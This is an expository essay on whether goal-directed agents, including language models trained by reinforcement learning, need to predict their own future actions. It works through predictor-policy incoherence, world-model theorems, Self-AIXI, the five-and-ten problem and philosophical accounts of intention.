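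Two other features of the Bellman equation count against a general push towards certainty. Its value is an average, so a model trained to maximize it gains nothing from a safer choice unless that choice raises the average. Li and colleagues write that models converge on recurring phrases in order to "lower-bound success", which would make sense for an agent that cared about its worst outcome. The equation also gives no reason to prefer one action over another of equal value, so if several sentences serve the goal equally well, the agent loses nothing by choosing among them at random.

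Training for success thus reduces randomness where a wrong action makes success less likely. The total reduction depends on how much of the task resembles the lock.

### Whether one model has room for both

Li and colleagues argue that training a model to act reliably makes it worse at predicting other people's text because the two tasks call for different probabilities, and a model can give only one set for the same input. If documents split 60/40 between two continuations, a predictor should match that split, while an agent should nearly always choose the continuation that earns the higher reward.

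A model can give them for different inputs, though. Base models already continue the word "bank" differently in a text about rivers and in one about loans. Similarly, a network could predict when its input is marked as a document and act when it is marked as a request. It would only need enough capacity to store both behaviours, which is presumably why Li and colleagues add the condition "under fixed capacity".

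They do not estimate how much capacity either behaviour uses, or show that the networks they studied had run out of it. They tried to retrain agent models as predictors, and the results suggest that the lost ability is hard to restore, but a lack of spare capacity is only one possible reason. If that were the cause, we would expect the conflict to weaken as networks grow. The limitations they list are the small range of models and model sizes, their focus on RLHF, and the cost of repeating the training with different random seeds.

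The condition also restricts the conclusion to single networks. A developer can keep the base model and use it alongside the agent, and the combined system could still represent all the text that the base model could. Li and colleagues themselves suggest such a system, in which a world model serves as a simulator that helps the agent model decide how to act.

### Theorems that capable agents contain world models

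Recent theorems may seem to contradict the idea that agents lose their world models. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. In the paper's setting, the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent can see the current state and follows a deterministic policy. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

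The proof works by giving the agent a series of either-or goals and watching its first action for each. For example, suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of attempts. The agent must try the door 100 times and, by its first action, commit to one of two results: the door opens at most $r$ times, or it opens more than $r$ times. A competent agent bets on "more than 20" and against "more than 40", switching around 30. An observer who tries every value of $r$ can therefore estimate the probability from the agent's choices, even if the agent's designers never gave it an explicit model of the door.

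Real agents are not perfect, so the theorem requires only that, for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered probability $\hat P$ is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability of the transition. For a door that opens half the time, with $\delta$ at 0.1 and goals up to 201 sub-goals deep, this comes to 5.3 percentage points. The bound shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate results reveals nothing about the transition probabilities, so such an agent does not need a world model.

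Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that the theorem also holds for agents that act at random, with a weaker bound and the extra condition that $\delta$ is below ½. This method of proof requires the condition because an agent could otherwise toss a coin between the two bets every time, which would reveal nothing. For the same door and numbers, the error is at most 7.9 percentage points. The result also covers agents that see only part of the environment's state.

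These theorems and the claims of Li and colleagues can both be true, because in the theorems "world model" has its usual meaning, a model of how the environment responds to actions, rather than a predictor of human text. A coding agent has to know what the compiler will do with a missing bracket, but it could forget how often programmers leave one out without becoming a worse agent. If each action just adds a token to a text, the environment's response is trivial to predict, and the theorems imply nothing about what people tend to write.

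The two kinds of knowledge overlap when people are part of the environment. An agent that negotiates by email has to predict how others will reply, so it has to keep some ability to predict human text, though it doesn't need to predict the opening paragraphs of novels.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) provides some evidence that acting and modelling the environment can improve together. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model to predict how environments respond. The training raised the accuracy of these predictions from 69.9% to 78.3% on records of command-line tasks, and it also improved the model's performance as an agent. In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages. The trained model correctly predicted that changing the routing table would not help, because the server checks recipients before it looks up routes, so it changed the recipient list instead. Before this training,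 the model had predicted the server's behaviour wrongly. These predictions are about software, so they don't show whether the same training would harm the prediction of ordinary documents.

Richens and colleagues assume a deterministic policy in their theorems for simplicity and do not derive it from the agent's competence. They also reject determinism as good evidence of a world model, since a policy that takes the same action in every state is deterministic too. An agent with such a policy could predict all of its own actions without knowing anything about its environment.

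Some of the goals in Cifuentes's proof allow an agent to do as well as possible while acting almost entirely at random. Suppose that an agent cannot see where it is, and that its goal is for the sticky door to open on at most 30 of its first 100 attempts, with no deadline. Once it has committed to this bet, it can choose every action at random and will eventually have tried the door 100 times. Because it cannot control how often the door opens, no other strategy has a better chance of success. The goal can be hundreds of steps away, yet the agent cannot predict any of those steps.

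Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking a long time might overturn this result, so the example is little evidence about agents that have to work quickly. But it does refute the general claim that a goal requires predictable actions just because it is distant. Predictability becomes necessary when wrong or wasted steps carry a penalty, as they do at the lock.

### From one trained model to all possible agents

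Li and colleagues' conclusion about possible agents and goals could mean that a single trained model can no longer imitate every kind of writer in its training text. The capacity premise, if it holds, supports that reading. The conclusion could also mean that training can only ever produce some of the agents that are possible in principle. This second claim covers every agent that training could produce, so evidence that one network has forgotten how to imitate novelists does not support it. The earlier premises would have to hold for every successful agent, including one that wanders until it has tried the door 100 times.

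Trained agents may also fall short of the full range of goals for a simpler reason. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic agents whose next action depends only on the current state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate $\delta$ below 1, it misses the required level of success on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore check an agent's world model one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. The result means that an imperfect agent of this kind will be competent at only some possible goals, however well it predicts itself. A developer who found that a trained agent could pursue only a limited range of goals would have to rule out this explanation before attributing the limit to self-predictability.

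## What an agent must know about its own later choices

An agent can make each decision well and still plan badly because it misjudges how it will act later. Karwowski and Douglas illustrate this with a mountain race. A runner chooses between a ridge trail and a forest trail, each of which later forks. On the ridge, one turn leads quickly to the finish and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, both turns lead to the finish, but more slowly. A runner who finishes by the ridge always wins, one who finishes through the forest wins with probability ¾, and one who turns toward the chasm never wins.

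Suppose 1,600 runners choose at random at every fork. Half of them take the ridge, and 400 of those 800 make the correct turn and win. The other 800 take the forest, and 600 of them win. A predictive model could learn from these records and run the race by imitating the winners. Since 400 of the 1,000 winners took the ridge, the model takes the ridge 40% of the time. Every winner on the ridge made the correct turn, so the model always makes it too.

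The model would therefore win every race along the ridge, yet it takes the ridge less often than the random runners did. With $p$ for the random runners' probabilities, the calculation is

$$\pi(\text{ridge}) = \frac{p(\text{ridge})\;p(\text{win}\mid\text{ridge})}{p(\text{win})} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.625} = 0.4$$

The mistake lies in $p(\text{win}\mid\text{ridge})$, which is ½ because half of the random runners who reach the ridge fall into the chasm. The model will make the second turn itself, and its own chance of winning from the ridge is 1. But it chooses the first trail as if an average runner from its data will take over at the second fork.

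*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) named this mistake predictor-policy incoherence. It makes an agent too cautious about any plan that needs several good moves in a row. In the paper's card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. A random player who starts with a diamond wins a quarter of the time, half as often as one who starts with a heart, so a model that imitates the random player's winning games starts with a diamond in only one game out of three. With ten rounds, the model would start with a diamond in only one game out of 257, although it would then play the other nine diamonds.

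A larger model or more records of the same kind would not help, because the model already predicts the random players perfectly. Making a model more predictable can even worsen its results. The model that copies winning runners wins 85% of its races, with wins along the ridge making up 40% of all races and wins through the forest 45%. If we lower its temperature to zero, it always takes the more likely option, which is the forest. The entropy of its first choice falls from 0.97 bits to zero, but it wins only 75% of its races.

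### Knowing one's own error rate

Now suppose the runner takes the wrong turn on the ridge with probability $e$. The ridge is then worth $1-e$ and the forest is still worth ¾, so the runner should take the ridge whenever $e$ is below ¼. A runner who errs 20% of the time should take it, despite having 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the next turn. The following table compares four runners who each choose the trail that looks better to them.

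| True error rate | Error rate the runner expects | Trail chosen | Chance of winning | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Ridge | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% | Forest | 75% | 80% |
| 40% | 0% | Ridge | 60% | 75% |
| 40% | 30% | Forest | 75% | 75% |

The first two runners are equally random, but only the first plans well. The last has a wrong self-model but loses nothing by it, because this decision only requires knowing whether the error rate is above or below ¼. A runner couldn't work out even that from entropy alone. A runner who takes the wrong turn 10% of the time has the same 0.47 bits of uncertainty as one who takes it 90% of the time, but the ridge is worth 0.9 to the former and 0.1 to the latter.

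Practice would still help the first runner, since cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% would raise the chance of winning from 80% to 95%. Li and colleagues are right that this kind of randomness makes success less likely, but the runner can make a good plan without eliminating it first.

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* compares two learning algorithms that differ in whether they allow for their own errors. An agent has to cross a grid from one corner to another, and a cliff runs along the edge between them. Each step has a small cost and a fall has a large one. Both algorithms usually take the action that they rate highest but occasionally take a random one, so that they can discover better routes. Both keep a score $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the algorithm called Q-learning moves the score of that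 step towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and the one called SARSA moves it towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

where $a'$ in the second formula is the action that the agent actually takes next. Q-learning's scores assume that the agent will make the best choice at every later step, while SARSA's include the random steps.

Q-learning settles on the shortest route, which runs along the edge, and keeps falling off during training. SARSA learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward as it learns. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, and picks one of four directions at random on 10% of its steps. Each step along the edge has a 2.5% chance of ending in a fall, so the agent loses about 25 points to falls, on average, over ten steps. Walking two rows further inland takes only four extra steps and makes a fall very unlikely.

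Both agents have the same action entropy, about 0.50 bits per step with these numbers. Q-learning does worse during training because it overestimates how well it will act later, whereas the model that copied winning runners underestimated this. If the random steps gradually stopped, the route along the edge would become the best one for both algorithms, and SARSA would move towards it.

### Retraining an agent on its own runs

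One remedy for predictor-policy incoherence is to let the agent run the race and train it on the results. In 1,000 races, the model that copied the random winners takes the ridge 400 times and wins every time, and takes the forest 600 times and wins 450 times. The ridge accounts for 47% of these 850 wins, so a model that copies them takes the ridge 47% of the time, up from 40%. Each further round multiplies the odds of taking the ridge by 4/3, which is the chance of winning on the ridge divided by the chance of winning in the forest.

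| Rounds of conditioning on success | Takes the ridge | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random runners) | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 47% | 86.8% |
| 5 | 68% | 92.0% |
| 10 | 90% | 97.5% |
| 20 | 99.4% | 99.8% |

In general, each round multiplies the probability of an action by its chance of success under the current policy, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a \mid s)\; p_{\pi_k}(\text{success} \mid s, a)$$

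Actions with above-average prospects gain probability from the others, so the average cannot fall. Karwowski and Douglas prove this by working backwards from the last step, since better final choices also improve the prospects of earlier steps. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated rounds converge to an optimal policy if the starting policy gives every action in every state some probability. Without that condition, the correct turn might be missing from all the records, and copying them would never produce it. The theorems also assume a fixed number of steps and exact retraining, with no errors from limited data.

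Early incompetence can leave a permanent mark on the agent's preferences. Suppose that the forest also guaranteed a win. In the first round, the odds of taking the ridge would fall to 1 to 2, because half the random runners on the ridge ended up in the chasm. From then on, both trails would win every time, so later rounds would change nothing. The agent would take the ridge in a third of its races for ever, playing optimally with 0.92 bits of uncertainty about its first move. (In their proof, Douglas and colleagues state that the original ratio between equally good actions survives retraining. It does not survive here, but the agent still reaches an optimal policy.)

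Karwowski and Douglas also connect retraining with temperature. If the agent's actions fully determine the next state, $k$ rounds of retraining give the same policy as a single round in which we first raise each run's chance of success to the power $k$. In the race, this makes the odds of the ridge

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^{k}$$

which matches the table. Raising $k$ amounts to lowering a temperature, but this temperature applies to complete runs. Lowering the temperature of each separate choice sent the agent into the forest. As Karwowski and Douglas point out, a developer can approximate the effect on complete runs without any retraining, by having the model make several attempts and keeping the best one.

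When chance affects the next state, the two procedures give different results. In the paper's example, the resulting probabilities differ by only 0.2 percentage points, but the gap can be much larger. Suppose that one action leads to a state with a 90% chance of success, while a second leads with equal probability to certain success or certain failure. Retraining multiplies the odds of the first action by 1.8 in every round. The power method instead compares $0.9^k$ with ½, so from $k=7$ onwards it favours the second action, as if the agent could choose to be lucky.

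Retraining thus replaces the average runner in the forecast with the agent itself and, together with this, moves probability towards successful runs. The second change makes the agent more predictable as it improves, much as Li and colleagues expect. A language model that writes without tools meets the condition about chance, because each token only extends the text. But Karwowski and Douglas leave open how closely methods such as RLHF resemble their idealized retraining.

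Douglas and colleagues tested the idea on tic-tac-toe with a Decision Transformer, a model that learns from records of play labelled with their results and then generates moves to achieve a requested result. They trained a 2.68-million-parameter network on all 255,168 possible games, asked it for wins, and had it play an opponent that moved at random. They then trained it on 10,000 of its own games, repeated that step, and averaged the results over four runs. A win counted as 1 and a draw as ½.

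| | Average score moving first | Average score moving second |
|---|---|---|
| No result requested, before retraining | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Win requested, before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Win requested, after one round | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Win requested, after two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The scores rose, in line with the theory, although most of the gain came in the first round. The researchers measured incoherence as the divergence between the model's play with and without the request to win, and this did not fall steadily. For games in which the model moved first, it went from 4.48 to 4.05 and then up to 4.63. This is consistent with their theorem, which only guarantees that the divergence vanishes in the limit, but the experiment cannot show that better self-prediction caused the higher scores. The network might have just learned which moves work against a random opponent.

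### Accurate forecasts of a random policy

To separate knowledge of one's own policy from certainty about it, we need a definition of coherence that allows random choice. Karwowski and Douglas provide one. Let $w^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability of success if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and afterwards follows its own policy $\pi$. A rule then turns these prospects into choice probabilities, giving better prospects at least as much probability as worse ones. A policy is coherent under the rule if it already chooses that way. For rules with a temperature $\delta$, this means

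$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; w^{\pi}(s,a)^{1/\delta}$$

The degree of incoherence is the KL divergence between the policy and what the rule recommends, added up over the steps of the task. States that the agent visits more often count for more.

With $\delta$ at 1, the coherent runner always makes the correct turn on the ridge, so at the first fork the ridge is worth 1 and the other trail ¾. The runner takes the ridge 57% of the time and wins 89% of races. It forecasts its second turn correctly but still has 0.99 bits of uncertainty about its first. With the same forecast and a temperature of 0.1, it would take the ridge 95% of the time. The definition requires an agent to rank its actions by what it will actually do afterwards, but doesn't specify how strongly it must prefer the better ones.

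An agent can also be coherent and perform badly. A runner who knows they would always take the wrong turn on the ridge will choose the forest every time and win 75% of the time. This is the best choice given the runner's habits. Because the runner never reaches the fork on the ridge, the bad turn adds nothing to the incoherence, but the runner also never practises it. Accurate self-knowledge can thus keep an agent away from situations in which it would improve, as when the model in the earlier example stops trying the ambitious opening.

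Karwowski and Douglas tested how coherence relates to performance in 140 small random environments with between 4 and 122 states. They started with a random policy and conditioned it on success four times. Within a single environment, return and coherence rose together, with an average correlation of 0.98. Since each round of conditioning tends to raise both, it is hard to tell from this correlation whether either one causes the other.

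Their other comparison used earlier work by Laidlaw and colleagues, who found that deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed where the best action for an agent that will act at random afterwards is also the best action for one that will act optimally. That condition fails at the first fork of the mountain race. Across the 140 environments, the share of states where these two actions differed correlated at 0.40 with the incoherence of the policy after one round. The correlation is in the expected direction but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Neither study tested a large language model.

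### Mistaking a guess for evidence

An agent can also be wrong about why it acted. Douglas and colleagues describe a stock trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, and who always makes a profit by buying before every rise and selling before every fall. A model learns from records that show the trades and profits but not the information behind them. It learns to predict a profit after any trade, which is accurate for the trader. When the model trades for itself, it picks at random and still expects a profit every time, although it makes one only half the time.

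Ortega and colleagues described this problem in 2021 and called it an auto-suggestive delusion. The model treats its own guess as evidence of something that only the trader could have known. Similarly, a language model might guess that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper, read the name in its own answer, and continue as if it had a source.

Making the agent's actions predictable would not fix this. A model that always bought the share could correctly predict all its trades and still expect a profit each time. It needs to know that its choice is unrelated to how the share price will move. An auto-suggestive delusion is a mistake about the hidden causes of choices the agent has already made, so it differs from predictor-policy incoherence, which is a mistake about the policy that will make the agent's later choices.

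Douglas and colleagues created such a delusion with a simulated padlock that had 15 switches. The first ten positions of the code were the same in every training game, and the last five were random. The experts in the records knew the whole code and never needed more than 15 moves. A small transformer could learn the first ten positions but had to guess the rest. Because every expert who flipped one of the last switches was right to do so, the model predicted that its own guesses would be right too.

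Training on the model's own games, including its failures, made its beliefs about what its actions achieve far more accurate but barely changed its performance. The divergence between the probability the model gave to the lock being open and the correct probability fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while the share of games in which it found the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model that had learned only from random play found the code in 0.05% of games.

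### Agents that plan with a model of themselves

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, designed Self-AIXI to rely on self-prediction where AIXI searches through its possible later actions. Self-AIXI starts with a large class of policies that it might be following. Given the history $h$, it predicts its own next action by averaging over them:

$$\zeta(a \mid h) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h)\; \pi(a \mid h)$$

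The weight $\omega(\pi \mid h)$ is the probability that the agent currently gives to $\pi$ being its policy. After each action, it raises the weights of the policies that predicted the action well and lowers the others. It has a similar mixture $\xi$ for its environment. It then chooses

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_{a}\; Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the discounted reward that it expects if it takes action $a$ now and behaves as $\zeta$ predicts from then on.

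Because Self-AIXI always takes the best next step, it acts slightly better than its self-model predicted. The self-model learns from this and predicts better behaviour in future, which makes more ambitious first steps worthwhile. This is like retraining the runner, except that it happens while the agent acts. Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI shrinks to zero over time. In their experiments with practical approximations, the self-predicting agent did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

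One of the theorem's strong assumptions is that the class of policies includes the agent's own, so that the self-model can eventually become right. This is not enough by itself, as a version of the mountain race shows. Suppose that a self-predicting runner considers two descriptions of itself. Under both it takes the forest, but under the first it would make the correct turn on the ridge, and under the second it would toss a coin there. It gives the first a probability of 40%, so it values the ridge at 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 and takes the forest. The first description is true, because the runner would in fact have made the correct turn. But both descriptions predict the same behaviour in the forest, so the runner will never learn which is true, however many races it runs.

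Catt and colleagues exclude such traps with an assumption they call "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the gap between the best possible value and the value the self-model predicts must not be much wider after an action the agent avoids than after the one it takes. In the race, the gap is 0.3 after the ridge and zero after the forest. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the assumption usually holds for Self-AIXI, but according to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments. The version of Self-AIXI that occasionally acts at random would escape the trap, because it would sometimes end up on the ridge and see which way it turns.

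The same work on grains of truth fills the other gap by constructing a class of policies that contains the self-predicting agent. It uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A program that did the opposite of what the oracle predicted would recreate the contradiction in Lloyd's proof. The oracle avoids this by answering at random, so that the program also acts at random and a forecast of 50% is correct. The theorems therefore allow the self-predicting agent to be random, and its self-model can be consistent even when its next action is random.

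An ideal agent may not need to forecast its own actions. AIQI, the main agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, predicts only how much reward will follow each available action, given its history. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and sometimes acts at random. As with SARSA, it predicts the reward it will actually receive, so its predictions account for the reward it loses by acting at random.

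If the class of predictors contains the true one, AIQI's shortfall from the best possible value eventually stays within any margin its designer chooses in advance. The true predictor depends on the agent itself, because the rewards depend on the agent's policy, which depends on its predictor. A reflective oracle can again satisfy this condition. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can meet the same standard for margins below ¼ of the maximum value, so long-run success requires some randomness, at least by this demanding criterion. All these agents are idealizations, so the results concern what self-knowledge can achieve in principle and don't address how hard it is to acquire.

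The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues go further by using a single model for themselves and everything around them. Each hypothesis describes a complete universe, including the agent's own policy, so the agent can learn about its surroundings from its own actions. This is useful when the surroundings contain similar agents, such as other copies of the same trained network, because the agent's choice is then evidence about their choices.

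The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If the agent believes the other player will make the same choice with probability $m$, it expects $3m$ points from cooperating and $m + 5(1-m)$ from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected score when $m$ exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. An agent that treats the other player's choice as fixed would defect whatever $m$ is, because defecting scores more against either choice.

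Meulemans and colleagues defend the first way of reasoning, known as evidential decision theory, for embedded agents. They also prove that an embedded agent that prefers simpler hypotheses always expects some relationship between its own policy and its environment, because a universe containing similar agents takes less information to describe.

The deluded stock trader also treated its own choice as evidence. It wrongly assumed that its choice was linked to the share price, when only the expert's was. Two copies of a network playing the prisoner's dilemma do share the procedure that produces their choices, so each can soundly treat its own choice as evidence of the other's. To tell these cases apart, an agent has to know what its choices depend on, and it can know that before it has any idea what it will choose.

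## Intending, predicting and deciding

Someone who decides in March to travel in June forms a plan and usually comes to believe that they will go. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can have the plan without the belief. If this is possible, people can pursue distant goals without firmly predicting their own actions, contrary to what Li and colleagues claim about agents in general.

### Intending without expecting to succeed

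In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Michael Bratman (1987) explains why people form intentions about the future. They settle some questions early because they seldom have time to think everything through when they act, and because they have to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves. For example, a traveller who intends to go away one weekend in June turns down a wedding invitation for that weekend and starts looking for someone to feed the cat. They don't reconsider the trip unless something important changes.

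Such plans are partial. In March, the traveller settles the dates and the destination but leaves the choice between train and coach for later, when they will know more. The early decisions depend only on there being a way to get there and the traveller taking it. The predictability they require is closer to outcome predictability than to action predictability.

According to Bratman, it is irrational for a person to intend to do something while believing they will not do it, but they can rationally intend to do it without believing that they will. One of his examples is a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows they tend to go onto autopilot once on the bike. The cyclist plans to stop but has no settled view on whether they will.

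J. David Velleman ties intention to prediction much more closely. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he argues that people want to understand what they are doing, and that this desire influences how they act. For example, someone who is walking up Fifth Avenue and suddenly forgets why will stop until they remember. Because of this desire, people tend to do what they expect to do. Velleman concludes that an intention is an expectation that helps bring about the expected action. The forum post on self-predictors defines actions in much the same way.

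On this view, every intention includes a prediction, but the prediction is only as detailed as the plan. A traveller who has not yet chosen between train and coach has not predicted which they will take.

Donald Davidson described a difficult case for this view in *Intending* (1978). A man presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten legible carbon copies. He is not at all confident that the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet. If all ten copies turn out legible, he has made them intentionally, so he seems to have intended something he did not believe he would achieve.

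Bratman can accept this description. Those who think intention requires belief usually reply that the man intends only to try, by pressing as hard as he can, and that he believes he will do that. Either way, he is unsure about the result. The note-reader was in the reverse position, knowing that the cataloguing would take ten days but not which box came next. The cyclist is a better counterexample to Li and colleagues' claim, which is about actions, because the cyclist is unsure what they will do.

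How confident an agent needs to be that it will carry out a plan depends on what else relies on that plan. If the cyclist forgets the bookshop, they can go tomorrow, unless they have promised to bring a friend the book tonight. In that case, they need to be more reliable or to put a note on the handlebars.

### Predicting a choice while making it

The cases so far involve a person who has already decided and may or may not follow through. Isaac Levi argued that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that someone who is still choosing between options cannot sensibly assign probabilities to which one they will choose. Wolfgang Spohn had made a similar argument in 1977.

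One of their reasons is that such a probability would be useless. White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* gives the example of someone who is wondering whether to get up and judges that they will probably stay in bed. If they treat this forecast as a reason to get up, then the more it persuades them, the less likely they are to stay in bed, so the reason disappears as they act on it. Treating the forecast as a reason to stay in bed makes no more sense, because they regard the choice as theirs and can choose against any forecast of it.

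The other reason involves betting. Many theorists define a person's probabilities by the bets they would accept. Someone who gives an event a probability of 40% should pay up to 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. Someone who is choosing between coffee and tea, and values coffee 30p more, should pay up to £1 for such a ticket on coffee, since they can choose coffee and collect the money. They should also pay up to 70p for a ticket on tea, since they can choose tea and collect £1, losing only the 30p of extra value they place on coffee. The two prices add up to £1.70, but the probabilities of two exclusive options cannot add up to more than 1. The prices depend on the person's tastes and the size of the prize, and Levi and Spohn concluded that there is no probability for them to measure.

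Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002) disputes both arguments in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*. The ticket gives the drinker a new reason to choose tea, so it changes the probability it is meant to measure, but this doesn't show that the drinker has no such probability. James Joyce also rejects the betting definition. He holds that a person who is deciding can have beliefs about what they will do, and that these beliefs may go beyond what the earlier evidence supports because they help to bring the action about. Alan Hájek (2016) rejects Levi's thesis altogether in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*.

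The thesis also has awkward consequences for other beliefs. Suppose that a student is deciding whether to eat the last slice of cake. They think there is a 60% chance that it will be gone by tonight, and a 20% chance that a flatmate will eat it if they don't. If $x$ is the probability that the student eats it, then

$$x + 0.2\,(1-x) = 0.6$$

and $x$ is 50%. To avoid having any probability for their own choice, the student would have to give up having one for whether the cake will be gone.

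White accepts that the forecast is useless to the person deciding but leaves open whether they can have one. Both arguments concern only the choice the agent is making now. As White points out and Levi emphasized, they do not rule out predicting a later choice and taking it into account. Someone deciding whether to phone their mother may reasonably consider that they will probably say something cruel once she answers. Self-AIXI likewise uses its self-model only for what comes after the current choice.

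Levi's argument does not refute Li and colleagues' claim, because their claim is about future actions. But each future action will become a present choice. An agent that plans to turn left tomorrow will have to decide tomorrow whether to turn left, and it should not turn left merely because it predicted that it would.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Some agents cannot receive a correct forecast of their own choice. Suppose an agent must turn left or right, and someone shows it a forecast before it moves. If it always does the opposite, any forecast it sees will be wrong. A slow planner could foresee its route with a faster computer, but extra computing power does not help this agent. An observer can still predict it perfectly by keeping the forecast hidden from it. An agent that forecasts its own behaviour cannot hide the forecast from itself, unless it forgets the forecast before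 it acts.

Giving the forecast as a probability sometimes solves the problem. Let $g(p)$ be the probability that the agent turns left after seeing a forecast of $p$ for left. The forecast is correct if

$$g(p) = p$$

and a solution always exists if $g$ is continuous. An agent that turns left with probability $1-p$, for example, makes a forecast of 50% correct. An agent that turns left whenever $p$ is below 50% and right otherwise has no correct forecast, because its behaviour jumps at exactly the point where the two sides would have met. The reflective oracle avoids such contradictions by the same use of randomness.

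An agent that always does what is forecast has the opposite problem, since a forecast of either "left" or "right" would be correct. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom and argues that people have it when they make up their minds, because they could truthfully predict either of two incompatible actions. Evidence about the agent cannot settle which prediction to make, so the agent needs another basis for choosing, such as a preference.

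Most goal-directed agents have no reason to defy or obey a forecast of their own actions. If turning left leads to the finish, the agent turns left whichever forecast it has read, so the only correct forecast is that it will turn left.

Even a correct forecast can cause trouble, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains. This survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about includes the "five-and-ten problem", in which an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Suppose that the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it won't take the $5. A common way to evaluate an action is to average the possible payoffs $u$, given that the agent takes the action:

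$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{five}] = \frac{\sum_u u\,P(u, \text{five})}{P(\text{five})}$$

Here the numerator and the denominator are both zero, so the agent cannot say what the $5 would be worth.

In this case the agent gets its $10 anyway. A different version of the problem leaves it with the $5. This agent knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each action would bring. Let $S$ be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof of $S$, and otherwise takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof, since half of $S$ looks plainly false. But the following argument shows that a proof exists:

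1. If there were a proof of $S$, the agent would find it and take the $5.
2. It would then get $5, so the first half of $S$ would be true. The second half would be true as well, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false, and the agent would not have taken the $10.
3. A proof of $S$ would therefore guarantee that $S$ is true, and the agent's own logic can establish this. By a result called Löb's theorem, whenever a logical system can prove that a proof of some statement would guarantee its truth, it can also prove the statement.

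Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. Its reasoning contains no error, and thinking for longer would not change its mind. An agent that looked for the shortest proofs first would take the $10 in this simple case. But in a more complicated world, the proof that taking the $10 yields $10 gets longer, while the misleading proof stays short.

A little uncertainty about its own actions does not reliably help the agent either. In another example from the survey, an agent almost always takes the left path and believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, since it would be malfunctioning at the time. If this is why it goes left, it has made a mistake, and it is unlikely to discover this because it almost never goes right.

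The agent could escape by occasionally acting at random, as Self-AIXI can, if it faces similar choices often enough to learn from them. With two options and a 1% chance of taking the less favoured one, the randomness adds only 0.08 bits of action entropy to each choice.

### Planning around one's own unreliability

*Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, 1986) describes Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor asks to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will put it off and never write it. If he declines, the editor will find someone less qualified who will write the review.

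Jackson and Pargetter hold that he ought to decline, because what he ought to do depends on what he would actually do afterwards. Philosophers call this view actualism. Possibilists reply that he ought to accept, since only his own will prevents him from writing the review.

Suppose his review is worth 10 points, the other reviewer's is worth 6, and having no review is worth 0. If he expects to write it with probability $p$, accepting is worth $10p$ on average, so he should accept if $p$ is above 60%. Like the runner at the first fork, he only needs to know whether $p$ is above that threshold.

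Berislav Marušić objects that someone who consults the evidence about their own future choices treats a decision like a fact about the weather, which he calls "epistemic evasion". White replies that a person can admit that a resolution made today would probably fail and still accept that the later choice will be theirs. For example, someone who emails their mother because they expect to be cruel on the phone is not denying responsibility.

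A low chance of following through does not always count decisively against trying. In one of White's examples, a man who has committed a serious crime is standing outside a police station. He expects that if he goes in to confess, he will probably turn around and leave without a word. He may still have good reason to go in, because confessing matters so much and a failed attempt would do so little harm.

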